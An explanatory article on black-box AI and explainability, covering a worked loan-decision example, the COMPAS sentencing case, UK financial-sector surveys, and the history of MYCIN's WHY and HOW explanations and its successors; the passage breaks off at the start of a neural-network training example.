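# Black-box AI systems and whether earlier systems were built to be explainable

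## What makes an AI system a black box

In artificial intelligence (AI), a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasons for an output they cannot follow. For example, a bank's program turns down a loan, or a court's software marks a defendant as high risk, and the person affected cannot find out why. Sometimes even the staff who run the program cannot. Since the 1950s, researchers have built AI systems in different ways. Some wrote rules by hand, as in expert systems, which reason with if-then rules taken from human experts. Others used machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples. Machine learning produced most of what people now call AI.

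Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, writes that tools and computing power were scarce in the early decades of AI. Success depended on data structures and logic that people had designed, so the builders could look inside a system and see what was going on. His account is more careful than the common one, which holds that early systems were explainable and that this was lost with machine learning. He traces the readability to the constraints, which leaves open whether anybody wanted it. A program may be easy to read because its builders aimed for that, or because nothing larger would fit in the machine. Distinguishing the two requires exact terms and some idea of how opaque present systems are.

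### The terms, on one loan decision

Suppose Bank A approves loans using three rules. An applicant must earn at least £25,000 a year, have missed no payments in the last twelve months, and spend no more than 40% of income on existing debts. Ana earns £30,000, has missed no payments, and spends 45% of her income on debts. Bank A refuses her under the debt rule. She can dispute the 45% figure, or pay off a loan and reapply. The rule list is an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output.

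Bank B has trained a neural network, a model of many simple connected units, on its records of past loans. The network takes the same three facts about Ana, rescaled to the numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each of four units in the middle computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Each of the four middle units multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds a constant b, and replaces a negative result with zero. The final score is a weighted sum of the four results plus one more constant, and Bank B lends if the score is above zero. Training sets all 21 of these numbers, sixteen for the middle units and five for the final sum. Ana's score is −0.3, so Bank B refuses her as well. The inputs and the decision are the same as at Bank A, but none of the 21 numbers stands for "debts too high". To explain the refusal to Ana, someone would have to work out the reason from all of them together.

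A mathematician could still do that for 21 numbers in an afternoon, but not for the millions or billions of weights in a large network.

Opacity is the property of being a black box, and a system is always opaque to someone in particular. Héder points out that "black box" is an odd name for a learned model, since anyone with access to the computer can examine every bit of it. The model is still opaque to people who don't understand what they see, and how much they understand depends on what they already know. IEEE P7001, a draft engineering standard that Héder discusses, therefore divides people into users, bystanders and experts, with auditors, incident investigators and advisers in litigation among the experts. For most purposes, it is enough to ask whether a system is opaque to the public, the user, the regulator and the engineer.

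Explainability is the ability of a system, or of tools applied to it, to give reasons for a particular output that a person can understand. Bank A's rules already provide those reasons. Bank B needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output without examining the model's inner workings. One popular method computes Shapley values. It starts with an average applicant, whose score is, say, +0.4, and replaces that applicant's debts, income and payment history with Ana's, one at a time. There are six possible orders for these replacements. For each order, the method records how much the score changes when Ana's debt figure goes in, then averages the six changes. It does the same for the other two figures. The results might be −0.8 for debts, −0.1 for income and +0.2 for her clean payment record, which add up to the 0.7 drop from the average applicant's score to Ana's.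 Bank B can then tell Ana that her debts counted most against her.

Another approach is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the whole network. Suppose Bank B finds a short rule list that gives the same answer as the network for 97 of 100 applicants. For the other three, the list gives a clear reason for a decision the network did not make. Even for the 97, the network may have reached its answer in a different way. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. An explanation can be easy to understand but unfaithful, and Ana would have no way of noticing.

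Transparency is broader. It means openness about a system's data, design, tests and use, whether or not anyone can explain individual outputs. Bank B could publish its loan records, its 21 numbers and its error rate, and Ana still would not know the reason for its decision. If Bank A kept its three rules secret, they would still be interpretable, but they would be a black box to Ana.

### Secrecy and the COMPAS score

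Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, wrote about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines, card-fraud detection and credit scoring. Burrell traced their opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, people's lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and form of learned models.

Even a simple formula can be a black box if its developer keeps it secret. The standard example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool from the 1990s that American courts and prison services use to estimate whether a person will reoffend. According to the article *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants are asked 137 questions after arrest, including whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 8 and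 above means high risk. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether that secrecy violated a defendant's rights. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included a COMPAS chart that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

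Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score because the company would not show him how it weighed the factors. The court rejected this argument by distinguishing the inputs from the formula. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as the number of his earlier arrests (12), and he could have corrected any of them. The court conceded that he could not see how each answer affected the score, but said the judge had worked from the same copy of the assessment. That answers the complaint that the judge had information Loomis lacked, but it also means that neither of them could follow the score. David Thompson, a defence expert, had also said at an earlier hearing that the sentencing court did not know how COMPAS compared a defendant with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin, New York or California.

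Under the justices' conditions, a COMPAS score cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge that Northpointe has withheld the weights, that nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The company did not have to disclose anything. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

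Northpointe made COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that its developer has said he did not design it for sentencing. A score is adequate for choosing a treatment programme, but when courts began using it at sentencing, judges and defendants needed the reasons behind it.

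Secrecy would be easier to defend if the hidden formula did something that an open one could not. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, checked this on records of defendants from Broward County, Florida. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid then fitted a linear model with two inputs, which Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives as age and the total number of previous convictions. It did about as well as COMPAS. A model of that kind fits on one line:

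score = a + b × (age) + c × (previous convictions)

A court could print the line on the sentencing form, and a defendant could redo the sum by hand.

Other researchers contested the comparison with lay people. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of them on the staff of the US courts, published a rejoinder. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms were more accurate than people in three other datasets. The comparison relevant to opacity is between two formulas, rather than between people and formulas. The two-input model was about as accurate as the other formula, but the data come from one county and neither is very accurate, as each is right about two times in three.

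The result also does not show that COMPAS uses a two-factor formula internally. The figure of 137 inputs may be misleading, because Northpointe's own guide, which the Wisconsin court cited, describes the risk scores as based largely on criminal history. Outsiders cannot determine how many of the answers affect the scores, which was Loomis's complaint. COMPAS is opaque to the defendant, the judge and the public, but the company's engineers can read it. Disclosure would remove this source of opacity.

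### Readers without training, and models without a readable form

Disclosing how a system works helps only people who can understand the information. If Northpointe had published its weights as a table, most defendants would have needed a lawyer and a statistician to interpret it. This lack of technical knowledge is Burrell's second source of opacity. It affects the public and many users, but not engineers or regulators with the right staff. The remedy is to explain the system in terms lay people can understand. Héder's example is a music service's message that other listeners to a song also liked the following ones, which replaces a description of a clustering method that few listeners would care to study.

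Firms often fail to explain their AI systems in terms customers can understand. In October 2026 Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a review of good and bad practice with AI. According to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the FCA accepts that a firm may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail. It still expects customers to know when a firm is using AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA objected to technical explanations that consumers cannot understand, and to firms that explain how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes.

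Burrell's third source of opacity affects engineers too. Even the person who wrote the training program and has every weight may be unable to explain why the system produced a particular output. This is partly because of the system's size, but its form also matters. A lookup table with a million rows is large, but a clerk can still find the one row that applied to Ana. In Bank B's small network, all three of her figures pass through all four middle units, so there is no single row to find.

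Gradient boosting, a type of model that banks use widely, falls between the rule list and the network. It builds hundreds of small decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. The method adds the trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. A single tree is easy to read, but nobody can keep the sum of five hundred in mind, particularly when income appears in half of them with a different threshold each time. Whether a readable model could do the same work equally well has long been disputed.

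A single system can also be opaque for several reasons. When a bank rents a large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots), the vendor may keep the weights secret, the bank's staff may lack the training to study them, and even the vendor's own engineers could not tell from the weights why the model produced a given output.

### How common opacity is

Claims that most AI systems in use are opaque usually come without a count, but regular surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA provide figures for British finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which drew on 118 firms, found that 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they had, while 34% reported a complete one. The main reason was that firms understood the models they bought less well than those they built. Much of the opacity they reported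 therefore seems to have come from using models built by others, and less from the mathematics.

The same survey is one of the few with data on types of model. Gradient boosting made up 32% of the uses of AI that firms reported, and transformers, the network design behind large language models, made up another 10%. Random forests (large collections of trees whose answers the program averages or puts to a vote) and decision trees came next, followed by a fairly even spread that included linear models and older kinds of neural network. The Bank gave no separate share for simple regressions or single trees. But nobody can directly read gradient boosting models or transformers, which together made up 42% of uses, and random forests, other neural networks and vendors' undisclosed models add to that share. Interpretable models were therefore probably a minority of what firms chose to report as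 AI. The survey defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, so a lender that has run the same regression scorecard for thirty years may well have left it out.

Most firms addressed the problem with post hoc methods. Of those using AI, 81% applied some explainability method. The most common was feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs by their influence on the model (72%), followed by Shapley values (64%). More than half used three or more methods, perhaps to be thorough or perhaps because no single method satisfied them.

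In the next survey, which the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Generative AI produces text, images or code and consists largely of language models. The nearest comparable category in 2024, foundation models, made up 17% of uses. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, and 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 39% of systems and 53% of those that firms rated most important. For these important supplied systems, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

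The 2026 survey had 196 respondents, a different group from 2024 answering partly different questions, and most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems. Firms also rated their own understanding, so a bank's claim to understand an in-house system deeply reflects what its engineers understand, not what its customers do. Within these limits, the claim that most deployed systems are opaque holds for the British financial firms that answered in 2026, if one counts systems and defines an opaque system as one whose model nobody can read. The claim was less clearly true in 2024. It could still be false for automated decisions as a whole, because the surveys leave out old scorecards and hand-written rules and cover only one industry in one country.

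The industry has begun to use the word "explainability" differently. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings in late 2025 at which several participants from banks and insurers said that understanding how a model maps inputs to outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems may do. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a working group of the consortium, a forum of public bodies and firms, later defined explainability by outcomes, as understanding decision-making and whether systems behave as intended.

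Outcome tests are useful, and they can be run even on a secret formula. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted in *Loomis* that New York State had compared COMPAS scores with later reoffending and judged the tool's accuracy satisfactory. But such a test measures how a system performs across thousands of people. Loomis would have learned nothing about his own score from it, and Ana would not learn why she was refused. In the terms set out above, outcome testing falls under transparency.

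### Four checks on what the builders intended

Neither an "explainable" label nor readable code proves that anyone meant a system to explain itself. Firms may apply the label because the system passes its tests, and old programs may have been readable partly because computers were small. Four checks give better evidence of intent. A system need not pass all of them, and a partial result is still informative. For example, it may show that the builders sincerely wanted explanations but never found out whether they worked.

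1. The builders stated the aim while they were building. Proposals, design papers and manuals from the time count as evidence. A memoir written thirty years later counts for much less, because by then explainability had become something to be proud of.

2. They made a design choice for it. Some part of the system should be there, or have the shape it has, because people were going to ask for reasons. Examples are rules stored in a form that the program can print, a log of the steps behind each answer, or a model restricted to a sum of separate contributions. Running a Shapley tool on a finished model does not qualify, since the model would have been the same without it.

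3. They gave something up for it. The price can be accuracy, speed, money, months of work or a trade secret. This check is harder to pass by talk alone, but it needs care. Dressel and Farid's two-input model suggests that readability sometimes costs no accuracy at all, and in such a case one has to look for the sacrifice elsewhere, for instance in a vendor's willingness to publish.

4. They tested whether the explanations served their readers. The test has to involve the people for whom the builders meant the explanation. An engineer's approval says little about whether Ana, having read her letter, knows what to change. The FCA's 2026 review contains both outcomes, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* recounts. Some firms assumed that their AI's outputs were clear and never checked whether different groups of customers understood them. One firm, which used AI to reword its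 replies to complaints, tried the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it, and they found it clearer. Clarity is only half of what such a test should cover, because readers can be pleased with an explanation that is unfaithful. The builders also have to compare the explanation with what the model actually did.

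## How MYCIN came to explain its advice

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. A group at Stanford University began work on it in about 1972. The doctor could type WHY or HOW and read a reason in English, and MYCIN is the first expert system that people remember for its explanations. Of the groups working in the early decades of AI, the MYCIN group is the most likely to have set out to build an explainable system. In 1984 Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, and Edward Shortliffe, who had started on the program as a medical student, published the project's papers as a book and added chapters that frankly described what they had intended and what had gone wrong.

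*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* traces the program to a plan for checking prescriptions. Stanley Cohen, Stanford's chief of clinical pharmacology, had been working on a system that warned doctors about drug interactions, and MYCIN's developers wanted similar warnings about badly chosen antibiotics. They soon saw that such a monitor would need an expert's knowledge of how to choose an antibiotic, as well as data from three separate Stanford computers. To avoid having to link the computers, they instead built a consultant, a program that asked the doctor for the information it needed.

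### Rules, certainty factors and goals

MYCIN's medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules. Shortliffe reports in *Details of the Consultation System* that the original version had 200 rules, and the number reached almost 500 by 1978. The rules came from specialists in infectious disease and pharmacology. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that asking these doctors for everything they knew did not work, so the programmers discussed difficult cases with them and turned the reasons they gave into rules. Under Rule 009, for example, if a bacterium is round and gram-negative, MYCIN concludes that it is *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. (The gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into two large groups.)

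The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). When a rule applies, the program computes

certainty of the conclusion = certainty of the weakest condition × certainty factor of the rule

If two rules support the same conclusion with positive certainties a and b, the total is

a + b × (1 − a)

Each new piece of evidence therefore closes part of the remaining gap to 1. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which the doctor had put *E. coli* at 0.3. Three rules then raised the total in turn to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The last rule must have contributed about 0.42, since 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 is about 0.74.

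MYCIN works backwards from a goal, a method that programmers call backward chaining. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism. The program collects every rule that has a conclusion about identity and checks each rule's conditions. If a condition depends on a fact that other rules can supply, finding that fact becomes a new goal, and the program collects the rules for it. If no rule can supply the fact, the program prompts the doctor to enter it. It tries all the relevant rules instead of stopping at the first that succeeds, because few rules give certainty on their own.

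Because MYCIN used backward chaining, nearly every question it asked came from a rule it was trying to apply at that moment. This made explanation easy, but the group had chosen backward chaining largely for another reason. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe write that they wanted to keep the program from having to understand English. No program of the time could reliably interpret a doctor's typed description of a patient, but if the program asked the questions, the doctor could answer in one or two words.

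### WHY and HOW in one consultation

In another session that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program restates how it has interpreted the question, prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037. In plain words, the main part of the rule is:

- IF the organism is gram-negative,
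- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it can grow with or without oxygen,
- and the patient did not catch it in hospital,
- THEN it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli* (0.8).

The display separates the three conditions that the program has already established from the fourth, which it still needs.

The doctor types WHY again, this time to learn why the category matters. The program moves up one level and displays Rule 003, which uses the category to narrow down the organism's identity. The doctor then asks about the numbered conditions that the program took as established, typing HOW 1.3 for the third condition of the first answer, which concerns oxygen. The program replies that it used Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for an organism that grows with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that grows only without it. When the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain,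 the program replies that the doctor supplied this result in answer to question 11.

If the doctor now answers that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 applies. Its least certain condition is the one about oxygen, at 0.8, so the program concludes Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

To produce these replies, the program keeps a record called the history tree while it runs. For each goal, the tree holds the questions and rules that the program tried, with a note of whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. The relevant branch looks like this:

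```
goal: identity of the organism
  Rule 003 needs the category
    goal: category of the organism
      Rule 037 needs to know if the infection came from hospital
        question 15
```

WHY moves up the branch from the current question, and HOW moves down from a goal to whatever settled it. The program then translates the rule it finds there into English. The programmers built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and wrote an English template for each function, so the program could translate even a newly added rule. Rule 037 changed over the years, and the version that Shortliffe gives has no condition about hospitals. When that condition was added, nobody had to rewrite an explanation, because the program produced its explanation from the rule itself.

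MYCIN's reply came from a record of the steps that had produced the question, whereas Bank B would need a post hoc method to explain its neural network. MYCIN's explanations were faithful for the parts of the program that consisted of rules. After the advice appeared, the doctor could also ask why the program had ruled out an organism, and it would look up what had stopped the relevant rules from succeeding.

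### How explanation became an aim

Buchanan and Shortliffe write in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the book's seventeenth chapter, that it would be misleading to call explanation a primary focus of MYCIN's original conception. They say they can no longer recall when anyone first stated the idea.

MYCIN's ability to explain its advice began as a debugging aid. To help him find errors, Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule behind the current question in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. At their weekly meetings, the group agreed that an English version would give a doctor a partial justification of the question, so they wrote templates to translate the rules into English. When their first journal article appeared in 1973, the command and its English translation were MYCIN's only form of explanation.

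At about the same time, Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published an essay on a program that advised on acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions by weighing probabilities and outcomes, but Gorry doubted that this was enough to make it useful to clinicians. He argued that experts could not use and improve a program directly unless it explained its actions in terms a physician could understand. They had to see the steps and facts behind a deduction before they could correct them. The Stanford group thought the same requirement applied equally to the doctors who would one day consult MYCIN, and saw that RULE did not meet it.

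Over the next two years, explanation became a major focus of the project. Randall Davis, a graduate student, turned RULE into WHY, built the history tree and added HOW. Shortliffe wrote a component that answered typed questions after MYCIN gave its advice, and Carli Scott and William Clancey extended it. The features were largely finished by late 1976.

This is a recollection from 1984, but it deserves weight because it runs against Buchanan and Shortliffe's interest. By then, writers on expert systems were treating explanation as a defining feature, and the two could have claimed that they had planned it from the start. Documents from the 1970s also fit their account. The group's first grant application, from October 1973, lists interactive explanation as the second of three components, after the consultation program and before a way for experts to teach the system new rules. A 1974 paper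 gives seven requirements for a program that doctors would accept, including the ability to explain its advice. The group had therefore written down the aim by October 1973, about a year and a half after work began, when the rule format was already well developed.

Other statements in the same book put the aim earlier. Scott and colleagues write that the explanation system was part of the original design, and Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, writes that MYCIN "was designed so that it could explain its reasoning". But Clancey joined only in January 1975, when explanation was already a major part of the work, and his remark fits the program he found better than the one Shortliffe had begun. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey's other version of the same article, describes the original design goal as a simple, uniform formalism that was easy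 to modify. For the earliest period, the record supports at most a wish for rules that the contributing doctors could read and criticise. The group tried another format, a network of linked concepts, but gave it up partly because Cohen and his colleague Stanton Axline found rules easier to follow. This readability was for the people building the system, and explanation for its users came later.

Simon Brooke, who worked on a later explanation system, takes the opposite view to Clancey. In a chapter called *History*, he argues that MYCIN explained nothing and that its explanations all came from TEIRESIAS, a separate program Davis wrote to help experts and programmers trace errors to particular rules and correct them. Brooke says it is his understanding that the project did not expect doctors to use or need explanations. The builders' record contradicts this. The English version of RULE was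 in MYCIN before Davis joined, the group added it with doctors in mind, and the grant application promised that the program would justify specific treatments. Brooke is right that the explanation facility grew out of a debugging tool and that Davis created its best-known commands.

According to Brooke's survey of older programs, INTERNIST, which diagnosed diseases, and MACSYMA, which did algebra, had no explanation facility, and their makers did not claim otherwise. DENDRAL, which Stanford researchers began in the mid-1960s, worked out the structure of organic molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer. Its EXPLAIN function only printed the contents of some internal variables at the end of a run. DENDRAL's makers were interested in explaining chemical data, and by 1978 they had still not added a way to question the program about its reasoning.

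MYCIN took its rule format from DENDRAL. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's founders, had promoted rules as a way to store specialised knowledge that a program could use on hard problems. The format later made MYCIN easy to explain, although DENDRAL itself had no explanation facility. MYCIN's backward chaining came from the wish to avoid English input. These origins support part of Héder's account, in which early systems were readable because of how people had to build them. His account leaves out what the MYCIN group did once they had decided that they wanted explanations.

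MYCIN's developers rewrote parts of the program that already worked so that it could explain them. The final choice of drugs was at first made by a LISP procedure outside the rules, and MYCIN could not justify it the way it justified a diagnosis. Clancey tried to convert the procedure into rules but could not convert all of it, so he combined an algorithm that proposed combinations of drugs with rules that evaluated them. He designed the algorithm to support explanations. The group later added calculations that adjusted doses to the patient, and adapted that code too so that the program could explain a dose. MYCIN did not need these changes to give good advice. They took several years of skilled work, and there is no record that they reduced its accuracy.

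Doctors who tried MYCIN complained that its questions did not come in the order they were used to. They expected to discuss where and how a sample had been taken as soon as anyone mentioned it. The programmers therefore gave each type of object, such as a culture or an organism, a fixed set of opening questions. This compromised MYCIN's explanations, because no rule had generated these questions and, according to Brooke, the program answered WHY about them with text written in advance.

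### What doctors wanted and what they used

For most of the 1970s, the MYCIN group relied on intuition about what doctors would accept, but in 1980 it surveyed doctors. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports answers from 146 physicians, who rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| Requirement | Average rating |
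|---|---|
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The first three rows are the top of the list and the last three are the bottom. The ratings do not quite support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. Each doctor scored the requirements separately, and the questionnaire never offered a choice between an accurate program without explanations and a less accurate one with them. The sample was also narrow. Eighty-five of the doctors had signed up for a course on AI in medicine, and the other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and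 university-affiliated local doctors who had received the form. The survey came after work on MYCIN had stopped, so although it could confirm the builders' hunch, it could not have guided their work.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. The group had meant to test it on hospital wards, but Buchanan and Shortliffe write in *Major Lessons from This Work* that they never did, although studies had shown its decisions to be excellent. The obstacles were practical. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared research machine was busy, one consultation could take half an hour or an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and felt no need for advice. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, and money for extending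 the rules was hard to find. From late 1978 the group kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects, and its rules went out of date as new antibiotics came into use.

Its successor, ONCOCIN, helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic to follow chemotherapy plans, and it went into limited use there in May 1981. The designers had studied the clinic's routine first. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that doctors filled in by hand.

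The ability to explain was thus not enough to get MYCIN onto the wards. Buchanan and Shortliffe concede in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they could not prove explanations made a difference without controlled studies in a clinic. MYCIN therefore fails the last of the four checks on intent, since its builders never tested the explanations on the doctors they had written them for. The limited evidence from the laboratory was mixed. Davis had let users add a number to WHY to get a summary of several steps that left out the more certain inferences. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) report in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* that people seldom used this option because they had to choose the level of detail themselves.

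### The reasons missing from the rules

The explanation facility came closest to being tested in the late 1970s, when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He expected to reuse the facility largely unchanged and was surprised at how little it could help students.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls an essay he wrote as a newcomer in April 1975 about why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule told MYCIN not to prescribe tetracycline, a common antibiotic, to a child under about eight. Clancey knew what every word meant but could not see why the rule was correct. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. MYCIN could display the rule and the goal it served, but it could not explain why the rule was true.

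The gap matters for treatment as well as teaching. Only a doctor who knows about the teeth can judge when to break the rule. If the infection threatens the child's life and no other drug will work, discoloured teeth are the lesser harm. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example. MYCIN had a rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, a drug from another family, but the rule omitted the fact that the two drugs strengthen each other against a dangerous type of infection.

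Clancey's second complaint was about the order of MYCIN's questions. In one meningitis consultation, the program asked in turn whether the patient lived in crowded conditions, had a recent history of alcoholism, had caught the infection in hospital, had ever had the spleen removed and had suffered burns, with a few other questions in between. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so a student looking for a plan behind the questions would have found none at that level. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 came before Rule 543, a faithful explanation would have given only the rule numbers as the reason.

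The conditions in some rules were ordered for a reason that the program did not record. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. Whoever wrote it assumed that children are not alcoholics and wanted to spare the doctor a silly question, but in the rule the age condition looks like medical evidence. The certainty factors were also ambiguous. Rule 543 gives 0.4 for *E. coli* in certain patients on steroids. Clancey found that numbers in rules of this kind usually combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, and a user who saw only "0.4" could not separate the two.

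MYCIN's rules lacked reasons partly because doctors found the reasons hard to give. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often could not, or offered tentative reasons after a long pause. Experienced people stop thinking about steps that are the same in every case, and MYCIN gave good advice without those steps. A full justification also has no clear end. The reason for the tetracycline rule is that the drug discolours teeth, but one can then ask why, and the answer leads to the drug's binding in bone and then to the chemistry of that binding. Most readers are content with the first reason, but a pharmacologist may want more. By 1993 Clancey had accepted the view that no system is a "glass box" in itself. MYCIN's rules, for example, were partly opaque to a student even though they were transparent to the specialists who wrote them.

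Clancey could make these criticisms because he could read the rules. He carried a printout of them that he had labelled "What Mycin Knows", and he could examine each rule for what it left out. In a postscript to his critique, he credits the rules' format with letting people inspect and improve the medical knowledge.

### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey addressed the problem of order with NEOMYCIN, a redesign under way by late 1979. He separated the medical associations, the classification of diseases, and the strategy for working through them, all of which MYCIN's rules had combined. He wrote the strategy as meta-rules, which are rules about what to do next, and they mentioned no particular disease. Under one meta-rule, the program pursued unusual causes if there were any. When the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN would look up its unusual causes in the classification and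 consider each in turn. A low white blood cell count is relevant to some of these causes, but the program would first ask a broader question, as a doctor would, about whether something had weakened the patient's defences. The program could now display its reason for asking this question.

The redesign took Clancey's group many hours of work with the people who originally wrote the rules, to find out what each condition was for. The explanation facility also needed new work, because a general instruction such as "pursue unusual causes" does not help a doctor unless the program names the causes and the disease. NEOMYCIN did not give the medical reasons behind the rules. Clancey showed how a program might do this, using a small one that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. According to its output for the rule about alcoholism,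 drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient less able to resist them.

William Swartout dealt with the missing reasons more directly, in a system for prescribing digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. His first version, in the 1970s, translated its own program code into English. According to Brooke, Swartout found fault with the translation because it included bookkeeping steps that no doctor would think of and described what the program did without giving the medical grounds. He also rejected the easy alternative of attaching ready-made texts to the code, because somebody could change the code without updating the text, leaving an explanation that was clear but false.

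In 1983 he published his solution, XPLAIN, in which a computer wrote the advice program and recorded how it did so. The process had four steps.

1. People entered a model of the medical facts, for example that low potassium in the blood makes the heart more prone to a dangerous disturbance of its rhythm, and that digitalis does so too.
2. They also entered general principles of treatment, such as reducing the dose of a drug when the patient already has a condition that adds to its dangers.
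3. XPLAIN started from a broad goal, giving digitalis safely, and used the principles and facts to break it into smaller goals until each was a piece of program code.
4. It stored the whole tree of goals, with the finished program at the tips of the branches and the reasons for each piece above it.

When the finished program asked for the patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why", it used the stored tree to explain that it was guarding against digitalis poisoning. It described how low potassium and digitalis both affect the heart, and added that it would therefore lower the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked the same about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that referred back to the potassium case. MYCIN would have displayed only a rule linking potassium to the dose.

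Because one process produced both the code and its justification, the two could not become inconsistent, as a program and a separately written text can. But the method was hard to apply, because someone had to write down the causes and principles before there was a program, and the doctors Clancey questioned had often been unable to state them. It also depended on people supplying the knowledge. A model that learns by adjusting its weights to fit examples has no such statements of cause from which to build the tree.

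## Neural networks from the 1950s to 2012

Neural networks are older than MYCIN. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified nerve cells in 1943. Copeland and Proudfoot write in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (1996) that Alan Turing, in a 1948 report, was probably the first person to consider building computing machines from such units, wired together largely at random. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at MIT ran the first computer simulation of a small network in 1954. Frank Rosenblatt presented his perceptron, a network that learned to classify patterns, in 1958. A good method for training networks with several layers became widely known only in 1986.

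### One training step, by hand

Bank B's network in the loan example was already trained. A smaller one is enough to show where such numbers come from. It has two inputs, an applicant's income (x₁) and years with the current employer (x₂), both rescaled. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden units, so called because the training examples do not specify what values they should take. Training starts from random weights, for example:

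h₁ = max(0, 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.35x₂)

y = 0.6h₁ − 0.4h₂

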